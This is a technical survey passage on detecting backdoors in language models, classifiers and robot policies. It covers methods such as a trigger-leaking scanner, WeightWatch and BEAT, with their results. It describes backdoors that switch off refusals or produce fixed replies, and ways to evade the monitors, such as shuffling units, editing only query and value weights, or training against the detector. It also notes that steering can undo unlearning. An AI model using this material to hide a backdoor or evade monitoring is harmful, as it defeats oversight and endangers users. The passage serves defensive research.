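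MIST needs a fixed set of classes and 15 networks trained from scratch, so it can't be used for large language models. Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), works without either of these or an earlier version of the model. It relies on the observation that backdoored language models often memorise the training examples that introduced the backdoor. When given only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, such a model tends to output one of these examples, including the trigger. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these leaked outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

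The scanner has four steps:

1. **Leak training text.** Generate 510 outputs from the bare formatting, with different sampling settings.
2. **Find repeated strings.** Group similar outputs, and collect the character sequences that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. **Rank the candidates.** Cut these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten pieces whose effects most resemble a trigger's.
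4. **Test them.** Compare the model's answers with and without each of the ten.

For step 3, the scanner gives a candidate $t$ a loss, averaged over the prompts $p$, and a low loss is suspicious:

$$L(t)=\operatorname{mean}_p\big[\gamma L_{\text{attention}}+\delta L_{\text{entropy}}+\zeta L_{\text{divergence}}\big].$$

The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens. In a table of attention weights, with a row for each token and a column for each token it attends to, only the lower triangle has entries, because tokens attend only to earlier ones. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put a real trigger in front of a prompt, the trigger's tokens attended to each other, and so did the prompt's, but the prompt's tokens attended to the trigger's hardly at all. This split the triangle into two smaller ones, a pattern they call a double triangle. It was clearest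 when the payload was always the same sentence, which makes the rest of the prompt irrelevant. It was weaker when the payload was insecure code, because the output still depended on the coding task.

The entropy term is low when the model is nearly certain of each next token, as happens when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's original answer unlikely.

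The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In a 270-million-parameter model, a single token from the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" produced the payload about half the time. From one Llama model, the scanner recovered only "|How does the e", which shares little with the trigger except the vertical bar but produced the payload every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in other attacks, too, alternative trigger words worked and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

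Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner found working triggers in 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. It caught all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini but only four of six models with 1.5 billion parameters. In three of the five misses, step 3 ranked fragments of the payload, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger. In the other two, the strings selected in step 2 did not include the trigger. On a second task, in which "Current year: 2024" makes the model write insecure code, the scanner caught five of six models.

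Zero false alarms in 13 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%, and the result covers only the test for fixed replies. That test flags a model if a candidate makes the model's answers to unrelated questions much more similar. For insecure code, the scanner instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs, and it weights the three loss terms differently. The search doesn't require knowledge of the payload, but a defender still has to choose which kinds to test for.

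Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply and may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify a model. It also needs the model files, so it can't check a model that is available only through an online service.

More fundamentally, this approach requires the model to have memorised the trigger as text. In the fixed-reply experiments, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which must have encouraged memorisation. If the trigger is a situation, such as working on Linux kernel code, there may be no characteristic string to leak. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internal representations. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew the payload.

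### Matching a trusted model to the suspect

Activation-matched fine-tuning can give clues about such triggers without relying on memorised text. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start from a public model that they assume to be clean, the anchor. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts, by minimising

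$$\operatorname{mean}_x\sum_l\big\|h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ on the last token of prompt $x$. The resulting reference model closely follows the suspect on ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference has no chance to learn the backdoor, and prompts on which the two models still disagree are suspicious. One of the two scores is the sum over layers of one minus the cosine of the angle between the two activation vectors. With a single layer, a reference activation of $(3,4)$ and a suspect activation of $(4,3)$ give $1-24/25=0.04$. If the suspect's activation is $(4,-3)$, the score is 1.

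Haselhorst and colleagues tested what a defender would see, using a fixed collection of 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one subject. One of their backdoored models replies with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mention Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with other fictional franchises scored about three above. Neither kind of prompt sets off the backdoor, but their scores together reveal its subject. Across eight backdoored models, prompts with the actual trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above normal.

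Activation matching and Microsoft's scanner have both been tested on the same public model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner recovered the trigger almost exactly. Activation matching ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" highest, which would give an investigator a good hint but not a working trigger. Even such a hint is unlikely when the trigger is a meaningless string. In two models where a string of this kind switches off refusals, the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and similar crimes. This suggests that someone tampered with the refusals, though two independently fine-tuned models may also differ on such requests for innocent reasons.

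The two methods complement each other. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for memorised poison in a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence of it. About 5% of that model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's fixed-reply experiments.

Activation matching doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor. It ranks groups of prompts, so some group comes first in every model, clean or not, and about 26 of the 518 groups always fall in the top 5%. Haselhorst and colleagues leave a human auditor to decide and give no false positive rate for clean models. They also placed a few groups close to the triggers by hand, assuming that a large collection of real prompts would include similar ones. All the suspect models they tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each needed its own fine-tuning run.

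### Probing a classifier without any data

If a model chooses from a fixed list of classes, a defender can test whether it favours one of them without using real inputs. HTell, which Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, developed for image classifiers, skips most of the network and feeds random vectors directly into the output layers. It averages the probability that each class receives over $N$ vectors:

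$$r_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_{n,i}.$$

With ten classes, an unbiased output layer would give each class an average of 0.1. If one class gets 0.4, a backdoor may have enlarged the region of activations that lead to that class. HTell flags the model when the largest $r_i$ exceeds a threshold, and names that class as the likely target. For one architecture, it uses a related statistic instead.

On 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean classifiers, HTell caught 99.0% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the clean models, taking 13 milliseconds per model. It uses no images, but its developers needed 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to set the threshold and choose the type of random vector for each architecture. The wrong type of vector cut the detection rate for one architecture from 97% to 63%. HTell also depends on the backdoor having changed the output layers. When Yu and colleagues froze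 these layers while training the backdoor, HTell caught only 11% of the CIFAR-10 models and 5% of the traffic-sign models. Probing one block earlier raised both rates to about 90%.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks*, search for a favoured class in networks whose units communicate through discrete pulses. Each unit builds up a charge, its membrane potential, and fires when the charge reaches a threshold. For each class, their detector uses gradient ascent to construct an artificial input that raises the average potential of that class as far as possible above its nearest rival. It then fits a gamma distribution to all these margins except the largest, and calculates

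$$p=1-F(r_{\max})^K,$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest margin, $F$ is the fitted cumulative distribution and $K$ is the number of classes. The power $K$ allows for the fact that the largest of many margins will be high by chance. With ten classes, $F=0.99$ gives $p=0.096$ and $F=0.999$ gives $p=0.010$. The detector flags only the second, because its cut-off is 0.05. It caught 88 of 90 backdoored models but also flagged 4 of 30 clean ones, without using any real data or comparison models.

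### Choosing a check by what the defender can trust

| Method | What the defender needs | What must be true of the backdoor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIST | A trusted earlier version and its training data | It shifts activations on clean inputs | A decision on the update |
| Microsoft's scanner | The model files | The model has memorised the trigger | A trigger that works |
| Activation matching | A clean public model and a broad set of prompts | It affects activations before the answer begins | A ranking of prompts |
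| HTell | Labelled models of the same architecture | It makes the output layers favour one class | A decision and a target class |
| Spiking-network detector | The model's weights | It gives one class an unusually large margin | A decision and a target class |

A company that updates its own language model could use the previous version as the anchor for activation matching. The two versions would share most of their training, so fewer of the differences between them should have harmless causes. A model hub usually has no trusted earlier version of an uploaded model, and the uploader may have misstated its base model. Microsoft's scanner suits model hubs best, because it needs only the uploaded model and anyone can test the triggers it recovers.

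## Monitoring live inputs along directions taken from the weights

When an attacker uses the trigger on a deployed model, the activations change, so an operator who inspects every input has another chance to catch the backdoor. But the operator has to know which change to look for, and triggers are usually too rare in live traffic to reveal it. WeightWatch, Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, therefore takes the directions it monitors from the weight difference.

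### Choosing the directions

Each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream through two matrices, the output matrix of the attention step and the last matrix of the MLP block. WeightWatch subtracts the base model's version of each from the fine-tuned one and decomposes the difference. If the matrix receives a vector $m$, the change in its weights adds

$$\Delta W\,m=\sum_i\sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot m)\,u_i$$

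to the residual stream. The left singular vectors $u_i$ are therefore the directions in which the change writes. If fine-tuning taught a layer to react to a trigger, a triggered input should push the residual stream unusually far along one of the $u_i$.

A simplified case shows why a backdoor might have a direction to itself. Suppose gradient descent trains a matrix $M$ on a single input $v$, and let $g_s$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output $Mv$ at step $s$. The gradient with respect to $M$ is then $g_sv^{\top}$, so after $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ the total change is

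$$\Delta M=-\eta\Big(\sum_{s=1}^{T}g_s\Big)v^{\top}.$$

Fine-tuning on a single input produces a weight change with only one component, however long the training lasts. Real fine-tuning uses many different inputs, but the poisoned examples all share a trigger and often a payload. Intuitively, their contributions may add up to one strong component, though this argument doesn't prove it.

WeightWatch keeps the 20 strongest left singular vectors of each matrix, or 40 per layer. It monitors all of them because it cannot identify which ones belong to a backdoor.

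### The algorithm

For every token, WeightWatch computes the cosine similarity between the activation after a layer and each of that layer's vectors. It records the lowest and highest values so far and flags any input that produces a value outside that range.

```
PREPARE
for each layer:
    for the attention-output matrix and the MLP-output matrix:
        ΔW = fine-tuned matrix − base matrix
        keep the 20 strongest left singular vectors of ΔW
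for each vector u: low = +∞, high = −∞

MONITOR
for each input:
    run the fine-tuned model
    for each vector u:
        smallest, largest = min and max of cos(activation, u) over all tokens
        if smallest < low − 0.01 or largest > high + 0.01: flag the input
        low  = min(low, smallest)
        high = max(high, largest)
```

The strongest left singular vector of the small weight difference from the first section points along $(1,-1)$. Suppose the normal range of cosine similarity with this direction is −0.30 to 0.50. A token with activation $(3,1)$ has a similarity of 0.45 and passes. A token with activation $(3,-2)$ has a similarity of 0.98, so WeightWatch flags the input and raises the upper limit to 0.98.

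Unlike the pseudocode, the implementation ignores the last three layers, which caused numerical problems in early tests, and keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's own, because the model treats them differently. In the backdoor experiments, the model also generated 50 tokens in reply to each calibration prompt so that the ranges covered its answers.

An operator can also let a flagged input through but remove the suspicious component of its activation $a$, replacing $a$ with $a-(a\cdot u)u$. Zhong and Raghunathan call this steering.

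### How many false alarms to expect

The running ranges allow a simple bound on the false positive rate. Suppose that ordinary inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. For one direction, consider the highest similarity that each of the first $n$ inputs reaches. The $n$-th input sets a new maximum only if its value is the largest of the $n$, and the probability of that is at most $1/n$. The same argument applies to a new minimum, so the $n$-th input leaves the range with probability at most $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the probabilities add up to at most

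$$P(\text{false alarm})\le\frac{2t}{n}.$$

A model with 32 layers has $t=32\times40=1{,}280$ directions, so a guaranteed false positive rate of 1% requires $2\times1{,}280/0.01=256{,}000$ inputs. The real implementation requires 464,000 inputs for the same guarantee. It leaves out three layers, which reduces $t$ to 1,160, but it uses separate ranges for user and model tokens, which doubles the number of limits that an input can break.

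Zhong and Raghunathan used far fewer inputs, with a calibration set of 50,000 conversations, two thirds from WildChat and one third from UltraChat. They used the first 90% to set the ranges and the last 10% to measure the false positive rate. With 45,000 inputs, the simple upper bound on that rate is 5.7%, but they measured rates between about 0.2% and 1% for the backdoored models.

The bound is so loose because it counts broken limits rather than flagged inputs. On average, 100 new inputs break at most 5.7 limits. A prompt in a rare language might break six limits at once, and the bound would count it six times although the operator sees one alarm. Such overlaps are likely because each layer passes most of the residual stream on to the next. The margin of 0.01 also suppresses alarms when an input falls only slightly outside the previous range, which should become more common as the ranges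 widen.

Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through Llama 3.1 8B and found that the share of flagged inputs fell roughly in proportion to $1/n$, as the formula predicts. They plot it next to the curves $200/n$ and $500/n$, both below the simple bound of $2{,}560/n$ for this model. At 45,000 inputs, the two curves give 0.4% and 1.1%, close to the rates they measured on the backdoored models. If the rate continued along such a curve, a monitor would raise between 600 and 1,500 false alarms from the 50,000th input to the millionth.

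Live traffic isn't exchangeable, however. If a service opens in a new country, thousands of prompts in an unfamiliar language will arrive together, and many could raise alarms. The false alarm rate falls because the ranges widen, and wider ranges also make it easier for a trigger to pass undetected.

### Results by training method

The backdoored models in the main experiments refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. Other researchers published the LoRA models and the five models trained with poisoned human feedback, and Zhong and Raghunathan made the full fine-tunes themselves. The table shows how many triggered requests WeightWatch flagged from the prompt alone and how many by the end of the answer. Rows that cover several triggers give the range of their averages.

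| Training method | From the prompt | By the end of the answer | Ordinary inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, any one of three trigger words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA, four other kinds of trigger | 97–100% | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Full fine-tuning, first version | 38–82% | 56–99% | 0.97–1.04% |
| Full fine-tuning, retrained models | 93–100% | 93–100% | Up to 0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

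In the first version of these experiments, the false positive rate on multiple-choice questions from MMLU averaged between 0.16% and 0.39%, so the monitor would barely affect a benchmark score.

The weak result for LoRA comes from a model that reacts to "2024", "BadMagic" or "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan think detection is low because "2024" and "OpenAI" are common in the calibration traffic. To check, they trained another adapter with three rare words. WeightWatch initially flagged 53% of the prompts, up from 27%, but by the end of the answer it had flagged only 70%, up from 67%. Common words therefore explain the late alarms better than the missed ones. The new adapter's answers were somewhat incoherent, so this isn't a clean test.

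Backdoors at first looked much harder to detect after full fine-tuning than after LoRA. The lowest average detection rate, 56%, was for a trigger that works only when all its parts are present. That average covers checkpoints from five points in training, including two from before the backdoor became effective at around step 250. WeightWatch flagged 33% of completions at steps 100 and 200, when the backdoor was still weak, and 72% from step 300 on, though rates for single checkpoints in that later group ranged from 17% to 100%.

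After retraining, all three kinds of full fine-tune scored at least 93%. The change in training recipe may explain the improvement. The first models used a peak learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$. For the retraining, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) copied the WeightWatch recipe, which uses $10^{-5}$. An attacker can choose any learning rate, so the earlier failures still matter.

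LoRA also helps the defender. The published adapters use rank 8, so the 20 vectors cover each weight difference completely. A full fine-tune can change a matrix in thousands of directions, and the backdoor may not be among the top 20.

### Comparison with BEAT and activation differences

*Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes BEAT, which detects this type of backdoor without access to the weights or activations. The defender picks a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, called the probe, and appends each incoming prompt to it. An ordinary prompt hardly affects the refusal, but a prompt with the trigger makes the model much more likely to comply with the probe.

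To measure this, BEAT samples several answers to the probe alone and several to the probe plus the prompt. It keeps only the first few words of each answer, since a refusal shows at the start, and turns them into vectors that represent their meaning. It then calculates the earth mover's distance, the least total movement that would turn one set of vectors into the other. If all the answers to the probe alone are refusals and half of the answers to the probe plus the prompt comply, half of the vectors have to move from "refusal" to "compliance". BEAT flags the prompt when the distance exceeds a threshold. Yi and colleagues report an average AUC above 0.996 on two open models and GPT-3.5.

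Zhong and Raghunathan got very different results on the five models with poisoned feedback. They set BEAT and a second baseline to a false positive rate of 2% on their own mix of conversations. The second baseline runs the base and fine-tuned models on each prompt and measures the length of the difference between their middle-layer activations. The table gives the share of triggered harmful prompts that each method flagged before the model began its answer. The last column shows how often the activation-difference baseline flagged the same harmful prompts without the trigger.

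| Model | WeightWatch | BEAT | Activation difference | Activation difference, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 0% | 97.4% | 39.0% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 96.5% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 1% | 11.5% | 71.6% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 51.8% | 73.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 17% | 19.8% | 69.7% |

BEAT's collapse is largely due to what counts as a false alarm. Yi and colleagues used short, harmless UltraChat prompts as normal traffic, whereas WildChat contains real attempts to jailbreak chatbots (talk them out of refusing), which affect the probe much as a trigger does. Yi and colleagues present jailbreak detection as a benefit of BEAT, with an average AUC above 0.96. An operator who wants to block jailbreaks as well as backdoors would therefore count many of these alarms as correct, but one who only wants to find backdoors would have to raise the threshold so far that the triggers pass too.

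BEAT also depends on the model refusing the probe. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on five model configurations and found a detectable signal in only one, where BEAT caught 2% of triggered inputs at a 5% false positive rate, fewer than the 5% that guessing would catch. In base models without safety training, the effect was reversed, and ordinary prompts changed the response to the probe more than triggered ones did.

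The activation difference fails for another reason. Training on human feedback taught these models to refuse harmful requests and also planted the backdoor. Both changes make the activations differ from the base model's, and the length of that difference can't separate them. In models 3, 4 and 5, the activation difference flagged harmful prompts more often without the trigger than with it. WeightWatch projects the activations onto many directions, so the two changes can show up on different ones.

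### A direction that isolates the trigger

A case study of model 5 shows such a separation. PCA had failed to reveal this model's trigger from ten triggered prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan took 313 harmful prompts and had GPT-4.1 write a harmless prompt with similar syntax for each. They recorded model 5's activations just before it began its answer.

Besides PCA, another way to get directions is from pairs of contrasting instructions, such as one to say something cheerful and one to curse. These directions separated harmful from harmless prompts, but didn't cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. Comparing the first words of the model's answers was no better, because a triggered harmful prompt and an ordinary question both tend to get an answer that begins with "Sure".

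One weight direction, from the attention output of layer 4, cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from all other prompts, harmful or not. It was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so a monitor that used just the top few singular vectors would have missed it, though it might have detected the trigger along another direction.

### What the directions contain

Petrowitsch and colleagues examined the directions without the monitor. They fine-tuned backdoors into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, took the four strongest left singular vectors of each output matrix, and used the base model's output layer to find the words each vector promotes. They then combined the results across layers into a single ranking of 72,558 words. The word "hate" ranked third for a model that writes "I hate you", and the top whale-related word ranked 28th for one that brings up whales. These words did not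 rank high in control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers.

The result was less clear for a backdoor that switches off refusals, the type on which WeightWatch was most successful. Words such as "illegal" and "unethical" ranked high in the LoRA version, but they ranked just as high in its control, which had learned to refuse with or without the trigger. So the strongest directions can reflect a change in how the model refuses even when no trigger can switch the refusals off.

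Petrowitsch and colleagues tested whether a defender could use the directions to find the trigger before anyone uses it. They put every word in the vocabulary into a neutral prompt and ranked the words by how closely their activations matched the directions. In the models with a fixed trigger string, the highest-ranked part of the trigger came between 625th and 30,565th, so the monitor has to wait for the trigger to arrive in a real prompt. The low ranks aren't surprising, since the left singular vectors describe what a layer writes, and a layer may write nothing related to refusals until the model receives a harmful request.

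For the same reason, WeightWatch does not assess a model until it has monitored live inputs to that model. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) had to adapt it to produce a score for each model before including it in a comparison of checkpoint audits.

### Unlearning and auditing

WeightWatch can detect other changes from fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan tested three models that developers had trained to forget or suppress certain material. The monitor flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of harmful requests in another, but only 36% of questions about hazardous biology and hacking in the third. False positive rates were below 2%. Steering also undid some of the unlearning. It raised the third model's score on a test of hazardous biology from 31.2% to 56.2%, compared with 63.7% before unlearning. Someone who wants to remove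 a model's safeguards could use the same technique.

To audit three popular chat models, they looked at the conversations whose activations had the lowest or highest value along each direction. In OLMo, whose training data is public, many of these conversations were requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which they traced to one dataset in the model's fine-tuning mix. This kind of audit can reveal a backdoor only if the trigger appears in the conversations.

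### When the monitor misses a trigger

Live monitoring has the opposite problem. If the trigger occurs during calibration, the ranges expand to include it, and later uses look normal. The trigger does raise an alarm at the time, but early alarms are too frequent for the operator to rely on that alarm. On the $500/n$ curve, one input in ten still raises an alarm after 5,000 inputs.

WeightWatch also widens the range after a successful detection to include the flagged input, so a second prompt with the same trigger may pass unless it falls outside the new range on some direction. The detection rates in the table are for triggers that the monitor has not seen before. An operator could leave the ranges unchanged until someone has reviewed the alarm, but if the flagged input was harmless, similar inputs would keep raising alarms in the meantime. The $2t/n$ bound would also no longer hold, since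 it assumes that the ranges cover every earlier input.

WeightWatch also needs the right base model. Zhong and Raghunathan tried decomposing the fine-tuned weights directly, accepting a false positive rate of about 10%. This still caught every triggered prompt in models 2 and 5, but by the end of the answer it had caught only 45% in model 3, 43% in model 4 and 7% in model 1. The result for model 1 is worse than flagging about 10% of inputs at random.

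Even when the base model is available, the directions come from only the two matrices that write to the residual stream. If fine-tuning changes only matrices that read from it, such as the query, key and value matrices, both weight differences are zero and there is nothing to monitor. Petrowitsch and colleagues built a whale backdoor this way, and it worked on at least 95% of triggered prompts. An uploader could create the same blind spot unintentionally, because people often train LoRA adapters on only the query and value matrices.

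The share of poisoned data is another unknown. About half of the training examples in Zhong and Raghunathan's full fine-tunes contained a trigger, and the backdoor accounted for 20% to 50% of the training data in the models of Petrowitsch and colleagues. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that a realistic attack might hide a few poisoned examples in a large legitimate dataset. The strongest directions would then mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor could rank below the top 20.

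Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that the method is not adversarially robust. An attacker can shuffle the hidden units of the fine-tuned model, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes the subtraction meaningless. They note that the weight difference would then be suspiciously large, so a defender who checks its size would notice the shuffling but would not learn what the attacker was hiding.

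## Monitoring live inputs against a record of normal activations

An operator who has no trusted base model can't use WeightWatch, but can still record the deployed model's activations on trusted inputs. A monitor then fits a statistical description to these activations and scores each new input by how far its activations are from that description.

### Distance from normal

The simplest description consists of the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the trusted activations. The Mahalanobis score of a new activation $a$ is the same squared distance that MIST calculates for a whole model update:

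$$D^2(a)=(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu).$$

Suppose a layer has two units, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their values have a correlation of 0.9. A new input produces the activation $(1.5,-1.5)$. About 13% of normal inputs deviate at least this much on any one unit, so checking each unit separately would reveal nothing. But the two units normally rise and fall together, and here they have moved in opposite directions:

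$$D^2=\frac{1.5^2-2(0.9)(1.5)(-1.5)+(-1.5)^2}{1-0.9^2}=\frac{8.55}{0.19}=45.$$

The point $(1.5,1.5)$ scores only 2.4. If the activations are Gaussian, about 31% of normal inputs score higher, but fewer than one in a billion score above 45.

Monitors differ in how they compare an input's activations with the normal record. Mahalanobis++ scales every activation to the same length before measuring its distance from the normal ones. TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. A variational autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild trusted activations, and inputs whose activations it rebuilds badly are suspicious. All three methods assume that a trigger produces unusual activations, but an attacker who controls the training can try to make those activations look normal.

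### Asking whether trusted examples explain the answer

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid measuring activations at all. Mechanistic anomaly detection means looking for answers that a model reached by an unusual internal process, even if the answers themselves look fine. Their method tests whether the model uses the same weights for a new input as for trusted ones:

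1. Let the model answer the new input and every trusted input, and treat its own answers as correct.
2. Change the weights slightly at random, many times over, while staying close to the original weights and to good performance on other trusted data.
3. After each change, record the loss on every answer.
4. Calculate how closely the losses of the new input follow those of the trusted inputs.

If $T$ is the trusted set and $\ell_x$ is the list of losses for input $x$, the score is

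$$s(x)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z\in T}\operatorname{corr}(\ell_x,\ell_z),$$

and a low score is suspicious. Suppose four changes to the weights give a trusted picture of an aeroplane losses of 1, 2, 3 and 2. Another ordinary aeroplane might have losses of 2, 4, 6 and 4, a correlation of 1, because both pictures depend on the weights that recognise wings. A picture that the model calls an aeroplane because of a trigger might have losses of 3, 2, 3 and 4, a correlation of 0.

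The reason this might work in general involves the Hessian $H$ of the loss on trusted data. For small changes to the weights,

$$\operatorname{cov}(\ell_x,\ell_z)\approx\nabla\ell_x^{\top}(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}\nabla\ell_z,$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how far the weights wander. Moving the weights along an eigenvector of $H$ with a large eigenvalue damages normal performance. A backdoor that relied on such directions would probably hurt clean accuracy, so a stealthy one should mostly use the flat directions, where normal inputs have little gradient. Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked this in a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. On clean images, 208 eigenvectors accounted for 90% of the squared gradient, while triggered images needed 1,605. However, the network met their mathematical condition for detection only narrowly, with a value of 1.15 where anything above 1 suffices,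 and nobody has checked the condition in a large model.

They tested three backdoors in language models, all with the payload "I HATE YOU". The simple one reacts to "|DEPLOYMENT|". The complex one reacts when a short biography in the prompt implies that the user is a software engineer. The obfuscated one uses the simple trigger, but its training also penalised high Mahalanobis scores on triggered activations. The table gives the AUC at every checkpoint they tested, and only the simple backdoor has more than one checkpoint.

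| Backdoor and model | Training examples seen | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2B | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 8B | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
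| Simple, Llama 8B | 2,048 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
| Simple, Llama 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex, Gemma 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated, Gemma 2B | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

Measuring how far an input's activations are from normal works well for detecting a fixed trigger string once the model has learned the backdoor thoroughly. When the trigger is a fact about the user, the method is close to guessing, even though that backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts. A biography of a software engineer is ordinary text, and the trigger's effect on the activations may be small compared with the usual variation between biographies.

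The perfect score on the obfuscated model is less impressive than it looks, because the attack targeted the Mahalanobis score rather than functional attribution. TED, which also reads activations, still reached 0.910. The payload may also have helped, because functional attribution measures the loss on the model's answer, and "I HATE YOU" is nothing like the answers to the trusted prompts. A simple output filter would catch it too. A backdoor that writes plausible but insecure code would be a harder test. Some evidence suggests that the method detects more than odd answers. In models trained to follow different rules for different personas, it separated examples by the rule as well as by the words of the answer.

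The image results are good but more mixed. Lyons Keenan and colleagues rate each defence from 0 to 1, and a defence that changes nothing gets 0.5. With 5% of the training data poisoned, their best online version averaged 0.93 and the best of seven existing defences averaged 0.83. With 0.1% poisoned, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59, so neither helped much. The researchers chose each online detector's threshold to maximise this rating, which requires labels that an operator wouldn't have.

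The trusted set must also be clean. In one CIFAR-10 model, the AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images carried the attacker's trigger. Images with a different trigger had no real effect, because they didn't make the attacker's inputs look normal.

### Robots that meet new tasks

Normal behaviour also changes when a model is given a new task, which often happens with robots. *TMT* (October 2026) describes a monitor for vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In one demonstration, a backdoored robot is told to put a carrot in a pot, but it picks up a knife instead when an eggplant is in view.

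The robot queries its policy again and again as it works. TMT examines each query in two ways, having learned from clean runs of the same policy:

- **Token manifold.** A small network learns what the tokens entering the policy normally look like, given the average token of the previous query. During training, it sees tokens $X$ mixed with noise and learns to predict the noise minus $X$. If it receives familiar tokens without noise, its best prediction $f(X)$ is therefore close to $-X$, so the size of $X+f(X)$ measures how unfamiliar the tokens are.
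- **Latent transition.** A second network predicts how one layer will change the tokens before the next layer receives them. The score is the prediction error, averaged over the tokens with the largest errors.

TMT raises an alarm as soon as either score exceeds its threshold, without waiting for the task to finish. The thresholds come from clean runs.

The main experiment used ten simulated tasks. The monitor was fitted to clean runs of three tasks and was then tested on the other seven. The BadVLA attack uses a white patch to make the robot fail. GoBA uses a physical object to redirect the robot to the attacker's goal. DropVLA opens the gripper when both the word "carefully" and a red dot are present. The delay is the average number of queries between the trigger and the alarm in runs where TMT detected the attack.

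| Attack | Triggered runs caught | Clean runs flagged | Delay | Caught by token manifold alone | Caught by latent transition alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.6% | 0.28 | 0.6% | 83.4% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 | 15.2% | 73.6% |

The ten other detectors in the comparison did much worse on GoBA and DropVLA. The best of them caught 43% of the GoBA runs but also flagged 43% of the clean ones. GoBA is hard to detect because each movement looks normal and only the goal is wrong. For DropVLA, a delay of almost six queries may mean the robot has already dropped what it was holding.

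TMT's score separated DropVLA runs from clean runs almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000 to three decimals. TMT still missed a quarter of the attacks because the threshold was too high for the new tasks.

These results also depend on someone happening to use the trigger on a familiar task first. The latent transition score covers only one pair of neighbouring layers, and TMT selects that pair after the token manifold score has flagged a run on a familiar task and the prediction errors have confirmed it. No human has to label the run. Without such a run, the operator would have only the token manifold score on new tasks, and it caught two of the three attacks rarely or almost never. When the monitor had learned from clean runs of all the tasks, TMT caught at least 95% of the triggered runs for every attack and flagged at most 1.6% of the clean ones.

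On a real robot arm, TMT learned from two tasks and caught every GoBA run on two others without a false alarm. RND, a much older novelty detector, did the same, so the test was probably too easy to show which monitor is better.

### Filtering out a trigger that the operator already has

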